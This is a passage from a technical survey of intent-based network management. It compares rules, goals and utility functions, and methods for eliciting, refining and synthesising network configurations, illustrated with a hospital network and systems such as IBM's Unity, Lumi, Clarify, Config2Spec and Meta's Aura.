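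All-or-nothing values also make the best division harder to compute. Balasubramanian and colleagues study the greedy method, which assigns resources one block at a time, each where it adds the most value. They use earlier mathematical results to show that the method achieves at least half the best possible total if each block can go to only one user and extra blocks bring diminishing returns. Without diminishing returns, there is no such guarantee. With the original formula and b = 4, the greedy method gives video its 600 Mb/s first and finds the best division. With all-or-nothing video, the first block adds no value to video, so the method meets the records' need instead and ends with a score of 4 out of a possible 12.67.

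### IBM's Unity prototype

*Unity* (Chess, Segal and colleagues, 2004) describes a prototype data centre of the same name, where IBM's researchers tried utility functions on working machines. A program called the resource arbiter divides a pool of servers among several applications. It queries each application's manager program for an estimate of how well the application would do with each number of servers, from zero to the whole pool. The manager needs a model to predict performance and a utility function to turn that performance into a single value. The arbiter then picks the allocation with the highest total value. It needs no other information about the applications, so engineers can add a new kind of application without rewriting the arbiter.

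Chess and colleagues preferred utility functions to fixed targets because several allocations sometimes meet every target. Suppose one application serves an automated process that works properly as long as it gets its minimum speed, and another serves people shopping on the web. The owner would want any spare capacity to go to the shoppers. A utility function can express this easily, but with targets alone, engineers would probably have to write special code into the arbiter.

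Walsh and colleagues tested the arrangement with two applications sharing three servers. One application simulated an electronic trading platform, and its value depended on average response time. Tesauro, Chess and colleagues (2004) give the figures for the same experiment in *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing*. Fast responses were worth up to 1,000 and slow ones nothing, with the value dropping fairly sharply around 30 milliseconds. The other application was a long-running batch job, worth 0 with no servers, 200 with one, 300 with two and 350 with three. To build the system model, the researchers measured the trading platform's response times with one, two and three servers at several levels of demand, and interpolated between the measurements.

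The reported run lasted 575 seconds, and the load on the trading platform changed about every five seconds. At low demand, the platform earned nearly 1,000 with one server and the batch job had the other two, for a total of almost 1,300. When demand rose, the arbiter moved a second server to trading. At the peak, even three servers could not make responses fast enough to earn anything, so the arbiter gave all three to the batch job. Once demand had fallen enough for three servers to be useful, it moved them all back to trading. The researchers later changed the utility function so that the drop came at around 40 milliseconds, which let the platform earn some value with three servers even at peak demand.

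So the trading platform had no servers at its busiest moment. This was correct under the stated function, since the batch job could earn 350 and trading could earn nothing. But the function gave the same value, zero, to a slow response and to no response, and most customers would care about the difference. Walsh and colleagues present the reallocation as optimal. If the platform's owner would have preferred slow service to none, though, the function failed to capture what the owner wanted, and a better optimiser would have made the same allocation.

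The experiment shows that the method can work on a small scale and respond to a change of objective without new code. It doesn't show that utility functions work better than rules or goals, because the researchers didn't compare them. Chess and colleagues acknowledge that the arbiter treated moving a server as free, which is realistic only in some settings. Measuring every combination in advance was practical with three servers, but Walsh and colleagues expected larger systems to need models that learn during operation.

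### From prototype to product

Chess and colleagues at IBM thought that a typical user should probably not have to draw a utility curve, and Kephart, also at IBM, wrote that people find utility functions "difficult and awkward to specify". Both suggested borrowing techniques for asking people about their preferences.

The product version asked for much less. In *Experience with Collaborating Managers*, Whalley, Tantawi and colleagues (2006) describe software in which the administrator sets only two numbers for each class of request: a threshold, such as a maximum average response time, and an importance value. The software builds the function from these. If the threshold is τ, the measured time is p and the importance value is z, the score for a class is

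(τ − p)/τ when p is within the threshold, and (τ − p)/τ × (100 − z)/99 when it is over.

Suppose two classes both have a threshold of 200 milliseconds and an actual response time of 300. A lower z means greater importance, so a class with z = 1 scores −0.5, while one with z = 67 scores about −0.17. The software tries to raise the lowest score in the system, so it helps the class with z = 1 first. Choosing a threshold and a z value is far easier than drawing a curve, but it also means that IBM's engineers chose the curve's shape for every customer.

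A companion product, which moved whole servers between groups, used something closer to goals, minimising the probability that any application would miss its target. In a talk, *The Utility of Utility*, Kephart (2011) called this the confusing old way, in contrast to Unity's query about value, and explained that the two products' release schedules had not matched. Kephart also reported experiments that saved power by moving work onto fewer servers and switching off the rest. The savings reached 65% without breaking service agreements, but they depended heavily on which of three utility functions the researchers chose, so the figure should be quoted with its function. One function, for instance, accepted 10% worse performance in return for 10% less power.

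### The case for plain rules

Rules are predictable. An engineer can read one, work out what it will do in a given situation, and later check the logs to see whether it did. With a utility function, an engineer who wants to explain why record transfers slowed down at 3 a.m. needs the weights, the model's predictions and the demand at the time.

Kumar, Cooper and colleagues (2007), in *Enabling Policy-Driven Self-Management for Enterprise-Scale Systems*, chose rules after studying a passenger information system at Delta Air Lines that processed about 9.5 billion events a year and had hundreds of state variables. Its goals could conflict, since serving 3,000 clients at once could make it harder to add no more than a second of delay. In their experience, a function that captured how well such a large system was doing "may be very hard to find". Their software instead used event-condition-action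 rules, some written by administrators and others learned from the system's behaviour. It applied only rules whose confidence level exceeded a threshold set by the administrator, and it displayed its reasoning. Kumar and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, so they could not show whether Delta's administrators would have come to trust it.

The main argument against rules, made by Clemm and colleagues, is that a rule omits its purpose. Suppose the hospital has one rule to reserve 600 Mb/s for video when W–D fails, and another to reserve 600 Mb/s for records whenever a large transfer begins. If both apply, the software has to reserve 1,200 Mb/s on links that carry only 1,000, and a person has to step in.

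That person could add a rule for this case that gives video 600 Mb/s and records the rest. This produces the same division as the utility function with a = 10 and b = 4, and nobody has to invent a weight. It may be the best solution for a hospital with three links, which have 8 possible combinations if each can be up or down. But ten links have 1,024 combinations, not counting changes in demand. Many combinations will need no rule of their own, but someone still has to work out which ones do.

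### Which form to use

| Situation | Form | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| There are few cases, the right response is known, and someone may have to account for it | Rule | If W–D fails, give video 600 Mb/s and records the rest |
| There is a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable, and usually room to stay on the right side of it | Goal | Keep delay to the data centre below 20 ms, by either path |
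| Services often compete for too little capacity, in too many combinations to list | Utility function | Divide the available capacity between video and records |
| Some outcomes are unacceptable whatever the benefit | Hard limit, with a utility function for the rest | Never let guests reach patient records, then divide the capacity |

A hard limit is a goal that the software may not trade off against anything else. An excerpt from a book on policy, published by InformIT, describes such limits as conditions that every snapshot of a system must satisfy. For example, if a snapshot of a bank's system contains a transfer of $10,000 or more, it must also contain the required report. This makes a limit nearly as easy to audit as a rule, but the software can still choose how to comply.

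If the limit is a term in the utility function, enough of something else can always outweigh it, even if its weight is very large. Suppose the link between the wards and the firewall site (W–F) fails instead. Guest traffic can now leave the wards only over the direct link, which bypasses the firewall site. If protecting the records is worth 50 and each connected guest is worth 0.1, the software will expose the records whenever there are more than 500 guests to connect. With a hard limit, it would consider only the options that keep guests away from the records, and maximise U among those.

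This combination works only if some option always satisfies the limit. Kephart described a data centre where the aim was to save energy while keeping every temperature sensor below a maximum. The formula multiplied the value of the energy saved by 1 if all the sensors were below the maximum and by 0 otherwise. One hot sensor out of ten therefore scored the same as ten hot sensors, though most administrators would much rather have one. Kephart replaced the sudden drop from 1 to 0 with a smooth curve. With its steepness set at 2, as in Kephart's example, a single sensor one degree over the maximum reduces the multiplier to about 0.12 if the others are well below it, while ten such sensors reduce it to less than a billionth.

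The smooth curve ranks the breaches sensibly, but it also lets a large enough energy saving justify a slightly overheated room. That is reasonable for temperature, where an administrator might accept the same trade-off. The hospital doesn't need a smooth curve for its limit on guests, because the router at the wards can always drop their traffic.

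## Finding out what the people asking want

The hospital has to supply details that its request leaves out, whichever form of statement it chooses. "Keep visitors away from patient records and make video consultations work" contains no figure for delay, no definition of a visitor, and no instructions for when a link fails. Some of these details probably seemed too obvious to mention, and others hadn't occurred to anyone. Even a perfect translator could not recover them from the words of the request.

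*Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations* (2025) gives the example of a university that wants to block ChatGPT's websites in all exam areas during the final exam period, to prevent cheating. Its network staff have to look up the address prefixes that OpenAI uses, decide which devices need new rules, and work out how those rules will affect the existing ones. They probably also have to ask whether to block other chatbots, since the request mentions only ChatGPT but students could cheat with any of them.

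Clemm and colleagues sum up the remedy as "one touch but not one shot". Ideally, the operator states an intent once (the "one touch") and software handles everything that follows. But a dialogue has to come first, in which the software fills in what it can deduce or learn, asks about the rest, and has the operator validate the result. The software can ask only about gaps it detects, however.

The gap in "make video consultations work" is easy to detect, since a limit on delay needs a number. Suppose the hospital settles on a one-way delay of at most 10 ms. That figure determines the path, because the direct link takes 8 ms and the path through the firewall site takes 12 ms. With a limit of 20 ms, either path would do. The stricter figure also makes video depend on a single link, and the hospital hasn't decided whether a consultation should go ahead at 12 ms when that link is down. The hospital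 would probably accept 12 ms in that case, but software that treated 10 ms as absolute would refuse the call.

"Keep visitors away" has a less obvious gap. Suppose staff traffic to the records normally goes through the firewall site for inspection. If the link to that site (W–F) fails, only the direct link remains, which bypasses the firewall. Should the wards then lose access to the records, or reach them without inspection?

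Either answer fits the original request. Leaving the records unreachable keeps visitors out, but it keeps nurses out too. If the records stay reachable, the router at the wards can still block visitors on the guest Wi-Fi by dropping all its traffic. This second arrangement is weaker, because no firewall would check the traffic of a visitor who had picked up a staff laptop, but the hospital asked for visitors to be kept away and did not mention inspection. Watching the network on an ordinary day wouldn't show which arrangement the hospital wants, because the two differ only when the path through the firewall is broken. A ward manager would probably choose access and a security officer would probably choose inspection, so the answer may depend on whom the network team asks.

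### Templates and restricted languages

One way to expose gaps in a request is to give people a form with required fields, or a small language that works like one. *Hey, Lumi! Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Network Management* (Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues, 2021) describes Nile, a language that reads almost like English. Every statement must name either a target or both an origin and a destination. It can also allow or block traffic, set a quota or a data rate, give start and end times, and add or remove a middlebox, a device such as a firewall that traffic passes through. If someone asks for a firewall without giving a location, the statement breaks Nile's grammar, and the software prompts for the missing target.

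To see how much Nile could express, Jacobs and colleagues searched the websites of 50 American universities and extracted 50 network policies, most of them about quotas, speed limits and access. They wrote all 50 in Nile. That is a good result for policies of this type, but universities publish them to tell students and staff what they may do, and have little reason to include instructions to their engineers about broken network links.

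Nile would let the hospital block guests from the record server. Its main operations can also set data rates and quotas and make a statement depend on the time of day, but they can't limit delay or make a statement depend on a link failure. So the hospital would have no obvious way to state its 10 ms limit or its decision about W–F, and nothing in those operations would lead the software to prompt for either.

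### Dialogue and confirmation

Lumi, the system that Jacobs and colleagues built around Nile, is a chatbot for managing campus networks. A small machine-learning model, older in design than today's language models, labels the important words in a request as locations, services, groups of users and so on. Lumi assembles the labeled words into a Nile statement and shows it to the operator, who must approve it before Lumi changes the network.

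In one example, an operator asks Lumi to inspect traffic for students in the dorms. Lumi displays a statement that covers students but leaves out the dorms. The operator rejects it, points out the missing word, and identifies it as a location. Lumi then adds the sentence to its training examples and retrains the model. Lumi asks for approval of every statement, however confident the model is. Jacobs and colleagues ask people to check statements instead of writing them because people can often understand a sentence they could not have written.

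Twenty-six people, recruited through mailing lists for networking researchers and campus network operators, tested Lumi online. Their five tasks were to send incoming Internet traffic through an inspection device, slow down guests' file sharing, set a data quota for students in dorms, block a website in the labs, and limit the server racks' data rate from 4 p.m. to 7 p.m. Of the 26, 23 completed at least four tasks. Lumi often had trouble with the times of day, probably because it had been trained on few examples of them.

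Participants approved 89.5% of Lumi's statements as first displayed and another 5.7% after correcting them. They rejected the remaining 4.8% even after giving feedback. One of the failed corrections shows that such a dialogue can require people to understand the system's categories as well as know what they want. A participant had asked for a limit of 10 GB "maximum download per week", a phrasing that Lumi didn't recognise. When Lumi asked what it had missed, the participant entered "10gb/wk" as the type of information and "Gb per week" as its value, instead of labelling the phrase as a unit of measurement.

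### What an approval proves

The 89.5% is the share of statements that participants accepted, which Jacobs and colleagues take as a sign that Lumi usually interpreted requests correctly. The study doesn't report how many of the accepted statements were wrong, so it can't show how well people catch errors. To measure that, researchers would have to plant faulty translations among the good ones and count how many the participants rejected. The tasks were also spelled out in advance. A participant told to set a quota for students in dorms doesn't have to discover that a quota is needed, or decide what should happen during an outage.

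One of the paper's examples shows how easily a reader could miss a difference between a request and a translation that reads well. The request is to put a firewall and intrusion detection between the gateway and the "backend" for one client, guarantee at least 100 Mb/s, and allow only HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. The Nile translation gives the destination as "database". It allows HTTPS but omits "only" and has no line blocking other traffic. This may be correct if the database is the backend and the network blocks all other traffic by default, but an operator can't tell that from the translation.

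Experts can make mistakes too. In Lahiri's example, they rated a formal statement as strong although it allowed an empty list. They understood the notation but apparently didn't consider that result.

Approving statements one at a time also makes it hard to notice how they interact. In *Establishing Trust for Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Networking* (Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues, 2025), the Lumi researchers compared pairs of policies published by the same university and judged 9 of the 213 pairs contradictory, although someone at each university had presumably read and approved both policies. The researchers point out that the contradictions may exist only on the universities' websites and not in their networks.

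The newer version of Lumi checks for such contradictions and asks for confirmation at several stages. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that operators can reduce the number of confirmations as they become familiar with the system. This would save time, but operators become familiar with Lumi mostly through common requests, which it has handled most often. An operator who has approved a hundred correct quotas has learned little about how well Lumi would translate an unusual request.

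### Questions about a case where two readings differ

Software can show operators a situation in which two readings of their request lead to different results, instead of asking them to approve a rule. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) presents Clarify, a prototype that takes this approach to router configuration.

Routers use ordered lists of rules. One kind, the route map, determines which routes a router accepts from its neighbours or announces to them, and another, the access control list, determines which packets it lets through. The router applies the first rule that matches. Operators often change a list by adding one rule, and its effect depends on where in the list they put it.

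In Mondal and colleagues' example, the operator wants to permit routes to a certain prefix if they carry a certain label, and to set a routing metric on them. GPT-4 writes the new rule along with a short formal specification, which the operator checks by hand. A separate program then verifies that the rule matches the specification. The rule is now correct, but the request still has two meanings, because the existing list contains rules that refuse some routes based on the networks they pass through. The new rule overrides those refusals if it goes at the top of the list, but is overridden by them if it goes at the bottom.

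Clarify searches for a route that the two versions handle differently. It finds one that carries the label and passes through network number 32, then shows the operator that the router could either permit the route and set the new routing metric or refuse the route. The operator's choice determines the position of the rule.

Rules overlap often enough for this ambiguity to matter. Mondal and colleagues examined 237 access control lists from a large cloud provider and found that 69 had overlapping rules, 48 of them with more than 20 overlaps. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 lists contained rules that overlapped and called for different actions. Excluding harmless cases, in which one rule is an obvious exception to a broader one, the figure was still about 18.6%. The campus's route maps were much simpler, and only 2 of 169 had any overlap. Better language models wouldn't remove this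 ambiguity, because the operator's preference isn't in the request or in the existing list.

The prototype can place a rule only at the top or the bottom. For positions in between, Mondal and colleagues propose a binary search. The operator says whether the new rule should override the middle one of the overlapping rules, the answer eliminates half the list, and the process repeats. A new rule that overlaps with 15 existing ones has up to 16 possible positions, and four questions are enough to choose among them. The search needs so few questions because it assumes that an operator who wants the new rule to override the middle one also wants it to override all the overlapping rules below that one. An operator who wanted one of those lower rules to keep priority would need more than a single insertion, and the questions might not reveal this.

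Mondal and colleagues tested Clarify on a small invented network. Configuring three routers took 33 calls to GPT-4 and 17 questions, and GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt. They call the work a toy demonstration and say much more experience with real operators is needed. The test shows that a program can find useful questions, but not that operators answer them more reliably than they check a paraphrase. There is some reason to expect they would, since an operator can judge a result without working out how a list of rules produces it.

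For the hospital, the equivalent question might be "A nurse opens a patient's record while W–F is down. Should it open without inspection, or stay closed until someone repairs the link?" A ward manager who has never seen a firewall rule can answer that. But Clarify compares two configurations that already exist, whereas here someone first has to notice that there are two possibilities. With only three links, the team can imagine each one failing in turn and ask what should happen. A large network has too many combinations of failures for that, so people would need software to suggest which ones to ask about.

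### Asking only as much as the decision needs

Some gaps concern how much things are worth, as with the hospital's weights for video and records. IBM's researchers doubted that people could supply a whole utility function, but a few facts about it may be enough to choose well. In *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (2012, first presented in 2003), Boutilier, Das and colleagues use the minimax regret criterion to decide when the answers so far are good enough.

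The regret of an option is the value lost by choosing it instead of the best one. If the values are uncertain, software can compute the largest regret that each option might turn out to have:

MR(a) = max over a′ and u of [V(a′, u) − V(a, u)]

Here a is the division of resources being considered, a′ is any other possible division, u is any set of utility functions consistent with the answers so far, and V is the total value. The software picks the division with the smallest MR. If even the smallest MR is too large, it asks another question.

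Take the hospital with its direct link down and 1,000 Mb/s to divide. Full video service is worth 10, and the staff can say only that full record service is worth somewhere between 4 and 12. The possible losses are greatest at the two ends of that range:

| Video / records (Mb/s) | Loss if records are worth 4 | Loss if records are worth 12 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 400 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
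| 400 / 600 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 550 / 450 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

Without further information, the best choice is 550 and 450, which can't lose more than half a point whatever the true value is. If the hospital can accept that loss, nobody needs to ask it anything else. If not, the software can ask which service should run short, a question the staff can answer without putting a number on patient records. If they choose records, then records must be worth less than 10, and 600 for video is best for every remaining value.

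Like Unity, Boutilier and colleagues' system has a central program that divides a data centre's resources among several manager programs. Unity's arbiter asked each manager about every possible allocation. In Boutilier and colleagues' system, the answers take a lot of computation, so the central program asks about only a few allocations. Because more resources never reduce a manager's value, the answers for two allocations also limit the possible values of every allocation between them. The program next asks about the middle of an interval that contains either the current choice or its strongest rival. In sample runs with three and four managers, regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of questions, and much faster than with questions picked at random. Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues (2005), in *New Approaches to Optimization and Utility Elicitation in Autonomic Computing*, later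 reported a faster algorithm and near-optimal allocations from very little information.

The method does badly when value jumps suddenly, as it would if every video picture froze below a certain rate. Boutilier and colleagues prove that with functions close to a sudden jump, it may be impossible to bring the regret below half of the largest value at stake, however many questions the program asks. This is partly because the program only asks about the value of a given share. It could instead ask a video engineer for the rate below which the picture freezes.

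Both papers put their questions to software, which can compute an answer and give the same one each time. They show that a good decision may need few answers, but not how accurately people would answer. It seems reasonable to ask a ward manager which service should run short, but the manager would probably have to guess what video at 500 Mb/s is worth.

### Inferring requirements from an existing network

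Clemm and colleagues also imagine a "zero-touch" approach, in which the system recognises what operators want from whatever data it has. Specification mining comes close, because it treats the existing configuration as evidence of what the operator wants. In *Config2Spec*, Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues (2019) argue that operators often don't know their own network's specification, because teams of engineers built it up over years and some of them have left. One operator told them that a plan to adopt a new monitoring tool had failed because the tool needed a specification.

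Config2Spec takes a network's configuration and a maximum number of simultaneous link failures. It returns every formal property of four kinds that holds under any combination of failures up to that maximum. (A formal property is a requirement precise enough for a program to check.) The four kinds state that traffic from a router can reach a destination, that it can't, that it passes through a particular router on the way, or that it is spread over at least two paths. Config2Spec starts with the properties that hold under one combination of failures, then simulates others and eliminates the properties they break. It checks the remaining properties with a verifier, which either proves that a property holds under every combination or finds a counterexample. It switches between simulation and verification depending on which is progressing faster.

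It handled a network of 158 routers in at most 2.7 hours with one routing protocol and 13.7 hours with another. Birkner and colleagues also ran it on a real 10-router configuration of more than 90,000 lines from Internet2, the American universities' network. Allowing for up to three failures, it found 3,339 properties in about half an hour.

Birkner and colleagues call the output precise, and it does describe precisely what the configuration does, but that may not be what anyone wanted the network to do. Operators told them that emergency fixes often stay in place long after the engineers who made them have left, and mining would turn the effects of such a fix into requirements. At the hospital, if nobody has blocked the guest Wi-Fi yet, the output would include "traffic from the wards can reach the record server". That property covers both the nurses, who need the access, and visitors, who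 have it by accident.

Mining can also lose things that people did want. The paper's running example has five routers, and a rule on router 5 blocks traffic to one destination over one link. While all the links work, the rule cuts router 5 off from that destination. If either of two links fails, the traffic takes another path and gets through. So when Config2Spec allows for one failure, it leaves the isolation out of the specification. It does record that router 4 splits its traffic to another destination across two paths, which could be a side effect of the link weights. If an engineer added the block to isolate router 5, the specification omits the one restriction that somebody deliberately imposed.

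The size of the specification also depends heavily on how many failures are allowed. For the 158-router network, it averaged about 17,900 properties with one failure allowed, about 700 with two, and about 7 with three. Someone still has to decide how many failures the network should withstand, because that can't be determined from the configuration.

An operator could review the mined list and delete the accidents, but at 30 seconds each, the 3,339 properties from Internet2 would take nearly 28 hours. Few people would read the last thousand as carefully as the first. It is more practical to mine the network before and after a proposed change and show the operator only the differences. For example, the hospital's team might learn that a new firewall rule would make the records unreachable from the wards whenever W–F is down, and could then decide whether that is acceptable before making the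 change.

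## Turning a goal into rules and configurations

Suppose the hospital has answered its network team's questions. Staff requests for patient records should go through the firewall site for inspection, but nurses may reach the records directly if the link from the wards to that site (W–F) is down. Guests should never reach the records, and video should take no more than 10 ms each way. These statements are much clearer than the original request, but an engineer still can't load them into a router because they don't specify prefixes, next hops or link costs. Deriving specific, enforceable rules from a general goal is called refinement.

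### Policy hierarchies

In 1993 Jonathan Moffett and Morris Sloman described an organisation's policies as a hierarchy, in which each policy helps to carry out one above it. A lower policy may cover part of the higher goal, set out a procedure for reaching it, or pass the responsibility to someone else. A scheme from the following year has four levels, which at the hospital might look like this:

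| Level | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Corporate | Protect patient records from people with no right to see them |
| Task-oriented | Inspect staff requests for records |
| Functional | Send traffic from staff machines to the record server through the firewall site |
| Low-level | On the wards' router, set F as the next hop for the record server's prefix |

Each level gives the reason for the one below it. If the record server moves to a new prefix, an engineer can compare the low-level rule with the functional policy and see that the rule no longer implements the policy.

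Moffett and Sloman identified three tasks in refinement: finding which resources a policy needs, translating the policy into operations the system supports, and verifying that the lower-level policies meet the higher-level one. Over the next decade, researchers developed many policy languages but did little work on these tasks. Engineers usually refined policies by hand and could not verify that their devices supported the resulting policies or that those policies would achieve the goal. In 2006, a team from Imperial College London and the University of Surrey argued that without refinement tools, the extra expense of policy-based management would remain hard to justify.

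The same team wrote that "generic automated refinement is not achievable", but thought semi-automated tools could be useful in a narrow area, where engineers can build in what they know about the application. Full automation was already possible in some very narrow cases. IBM's researchers, for example, had proposed recording a website's average response time with different numbers of servers in a table. Software could then look up how many servers it needed to meet a required response time. This works only where somebody can build the table, and only for requests about something the table records.

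### Goals and subgoals in KAOS

For a more general method, the team turned to requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do. It used KAOS, a method that breaks goals down into subgoals. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde distinguishes four types of goal by how they constrain a system over time:

- Achieve: a condition must hold at some point in the future, as when a nurse's request reaches the record server.
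- Cease: a condition must stop holding at some point, as when a temporary doctor's access ends.
- Maintain: a condition must always hold, perhaps with a stated exception, such as video delay staying within 10 ms.
- Avoid: a condition must never hold, such as a guest's packet reaching the record server.

Analysts arrange the goals in a graph. Satisfying all the subgoals in an AND branch is enough to satisfy the parent goal, while in an OR branch any one of them is enough. Analysts work downwards by asking how the system could meet a goal, and upwards by asking why anyone wants it. A branch ends when a single person, device or program can take responsibility for the goal. The goal becomes a requirement if the responsible party is part of the software being designed, and otherwise an assumption, which the software can't enforce. For the hospital's network, "the firewall forwards valid requests"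 would be a requirement and "nurses don't lend their laptops to visitors" an assumption.

Asking why a rule exists can reveal a missing goal as well as a reason. Van Lamsweerde's main example is a train control system for the San Francisco Bay Area, whose original document required that trains never enter a closed gate. The rule is meant to keep trains off a switch set in the wrong position. But a train could obey it and still run onto such a switch if the gate were open. Analysts compared the rule with its purpose and found the missing goal, which is that a gate must be closed whenever its switch is wrongly set.

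KAOS also has a library of refinement patterns that logicians have proved correct once, so that analysts can reuse them without repeating the proofs. One common pattern introduces a milestone. It starts from an Achieve goal:

P ⇒ ◊Q

This means that whenever P holds, Q will hold at some time in the future. The pattern replaces it with two subgoals:

P ⇒ ◊R and R ⇒ ◊Q

In the hospital example, let P mean "a nurse in the wards has requested a record", R mean "that request has reached the firewall", and Q mean "that request has reached the record server". The first subgoal is that every request from the wards reaches the firewall (P leads to R), and the second is that every request at the firewall reaches the server (R leads to Q).

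The two subgoals entail the parent goal. Whenever P holds, the first subgoal ensures that R holds at some later moment, and the second ensures that Q holds at some moment after that, as the parent goal requires.

None of this proves that the parent goal matches what the hospital asked for, and it doesn't. A request that arrives after an hour satisfies P ⇒ ◊Q, because "at some time" sets no deadline. So does a request that takes the direct link and bypasses the firewall. Inspection appears only in the subgoals, as a means of getting to the server, so a later engineer could replace them with a faster route and still prove the parent goal. Even the subgoals don't guarantee inspection before delivery, because a network could satisfy both by sending one copy of the request straight to the server and another through the firewall. To capture the decision, the team would need a separate goal that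 the server never receives a request before the firewall has inspected it, with an exception for when W–F is down.

A second pattern, which divides a goal by cases, shows how formal refinement can catch an omission. Suppose a train in one block of track must eventually reach the next. An analyst might propose only two subgoals, that the train will move on if the signal is at "go" and that the signal will eventually change to "go". The pattern requires a third, that the train stay in its block until it reaches the next one. Otherwise the train might leave before the signal changes, and the first subgoal would no longer apply to it.

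For a complete graph, van Lamsweerde states the condition that every goal g must meet:

requirements, assumptions, domain properties ⊨ g

Domain properties are facts about the setting, such as the time a signal takes to travel through a cable. Van Lamsweerde's condition is close to the upper line of Sion and April's two conditions, but it also requires that the three sets not contradict each other. This is necessary because any statement follows from a contradiction. If the hospital assumed both that W–F never fails and that it fails every Tuesday, a prover could derive every goal on the list, including those the network can't meet.

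First drafts of goals also tend to be too ideal. KAOS therefore has analysts look for obstacles, conditions that would make a goal false. A broken W–F link is an obstacle to "every request reaches the firewall". Analysts can then prevent the obstacle (perhaps with a second cable), weaken the goal, or give the job to another component. This gives them a systematic way to raise the question that the hospital's staff answered about W–F, but it finds only obstacles to goals already in the graph. In *Requirements Engineering* (2008), van Lamsweerde lists adequacy as a quality requirements need in addition to completeness and consistency. Requirements can be consistent, and complete with respect to the stated goals, even when those goals are wrong.

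### Deriving the operations

Subgoals still have to become operations that devices can carry out. The team from Imperial and Surrey found these operations by abduction, which is reasoning backwards from a desired result to events that would produce it. Engineers first draw a state chart for each part of the system, showing its possible states and the events or operations that move it from one to another. Software translates the chart into event calculus, a logic for describing how events change what is true over time. A typical rule states that if a certain condition holds when an event happens, another condition begins to hold. The software then looks for a strategy S such that

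SD, S ⊢ G

where SD is the description of the system, G is the goal, and ⊢ means that the goal follows from the other two.

In the team's first example, the customer AOL asks a network provider for a 10 Mb/s connection between two routers, with a 20 ms delay and no packet loss. The top goal is for the provider to process every such request. The software can't find a strategy for this because the chart has no state called "processed", so the goal needs an OR branch with three options: accept the request, reject it, or make a counteroffer. The administrator picks acceptance. Working backwards, the software finds that a request must be registered before it can be accepted, and must arrive before it can be registered, so the strategy is to register the request and then accept it. The administrator adds the conditions by hand, including that the customer is AOL and that enough capacity is free.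 The result is an event-condition-action rule in Ponder, the policy language from Sloman's group.

The second example concerns busy periods. If traffic uses more than 85% of its allocation between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., the network should increase the allocation by 10% and divide any spare capacity equally. Abduction adds a useful condition that the administrator hadn't mentioned, which is that the new allocation must stay below a maximum set when the network was planned. The software takes this condition from the state chart. However, the finished rule leaves out the 85% and responds to any alarm about increased use, so it matches the request only if someone has set the alarm to go off at 85%.

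The team tested the rules on these two worked scenarios from TEQUILA, a European research design for managing traffic, but not on a working network. The method could not calculate values, such as how much capacity a link should get, and administrators had to choose between strategies when several would work.

Researchers at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, also working with Surrey, instead used a model checker, a program that explores the states a modelled system can reach. Engineers normally use one to look for faults. They give it a requirement, and if the system can violate the requirement, the program returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. To get a plan, they give it the requirement that the system never reaches the goal, so any counterexample is a sequence of steps that reaches it. Unlike the version based on event calculus, this one lets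 engineers specify the order in which the system must reach subgoals.

The Catalan group also tested its method on TEQUILA. A developer draws the goal graphs and lists the alternatives while designing the system, and an administrator later chooses among them. In the test, the administrator wanted as many subscriptions as possible with the highest confidence of delivering the agreed quality, along with five other goals. The software produced 25 enforceable rules in less than three seconds.

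That time covers only the last step. The developer had already worked out which settings served which goals, and the administrator had chosen "conservative" settings for admitting subscribers. Whether those settings give the most subscriptions depends on how customers behave, and the group acknowledged that its method had no feedback from the network's performance to check this.

### Computing a configuration from requirements

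In configuration synthesis, the operator writes a formal specification of how traffic should flow. Software then computes the device settings that produce that flow, skipping the separate strategies and rules.

Propane, a compiler from 2016, lets an operator describe the paths that traffic may take and rank them. For staff traffic to the record server, the hospital could rank the path W–F–D above W–D. Traffic would then take W–D if the path through the firewall broke, whereas leaving out W–D would make the records unreachable. The compiler combines the path descriptions with a map of the network to produce a graph that tracks how far along a permitted path each route announcement has travelled. It then turns this graph into filters and preferences for BGP, the protocol that operators use for routing by policy.

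NetComplete (2018) starts with a configuration in which the operator has left some values blank. It expresses the routing protocols' behaviour and the operator's requirements as logical constraints, with an unknown for each blank. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints.

The hospital's network is small enough to solve by hand. Let x be the routing cost of the direct link W–D, y the cost of W–F and z the cost of F–D. Routers choose the path with the lowest total cost. Video must take the direct link to meet its 10 ms limit, and requests for records must go through the firewall site:

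- Video: x < y + z
- Records: y + z < x

No link costs can satisfy both. The record and video servers are both at the data centre, so a protocol with one cost per link will send all traffic from the wards to either server along the same route. A solver would report that there is no solution, which is useful to know before anyone spends time adjusting costs.

The engineers can get round this by adding another blank for a static route, a fixed instruction on one router that overrides the protocol for one prefix. If the wards' router has a static route sending the record server's prefix to F, the costs for records only have to make the router at F prefer its own link to the data centre over the path back through the wards, so z < x + y. Using the delays as costs, x = 8, y = 6 and z = 6 meet both requirements, since 8 < 12 and 6 < 14. If W–F fails, the wards' router stops using the static route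 and the records remain reachable over the direct link, as the hospital decided.

Such constraints become much harder to solve as networks grow. SyNet, a solver-based system from 2017, could configure networks of more than 50 routers. A later neural network worked up to 490 times as fast as solver-based methods, but its configurations met only just over 92% of the requirements on average. That might be enough for balancing loads, but not for the hospital if the rule about guests was one of the requirements it missed. Language models now do part of the work. *CEGS* (2025) describes a system that finds relevant examples in device documentation and adapts them. It configured a network of 1,094 devices correctly without human help.

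### Aura at Meta

*Practical Intent-driven Routing Configuration Synthesis* (Ramanathan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of synthesis in daily use. It describes Aura, a system that by then had been running in some of Meta's data centres for more than two years and was compiling policies for hundreds of thousands of switches every day.

Earlier synthesisers computed one configuration for one fixed set of requirements, but Meta's requirements kept changing. Deploying a new configuration also took longer than computing it. Updating a switch took up to 4.5 hours on average because engineers first had to move its traffic elsewhere, and an average policy change affected at least a quarter of the switches.

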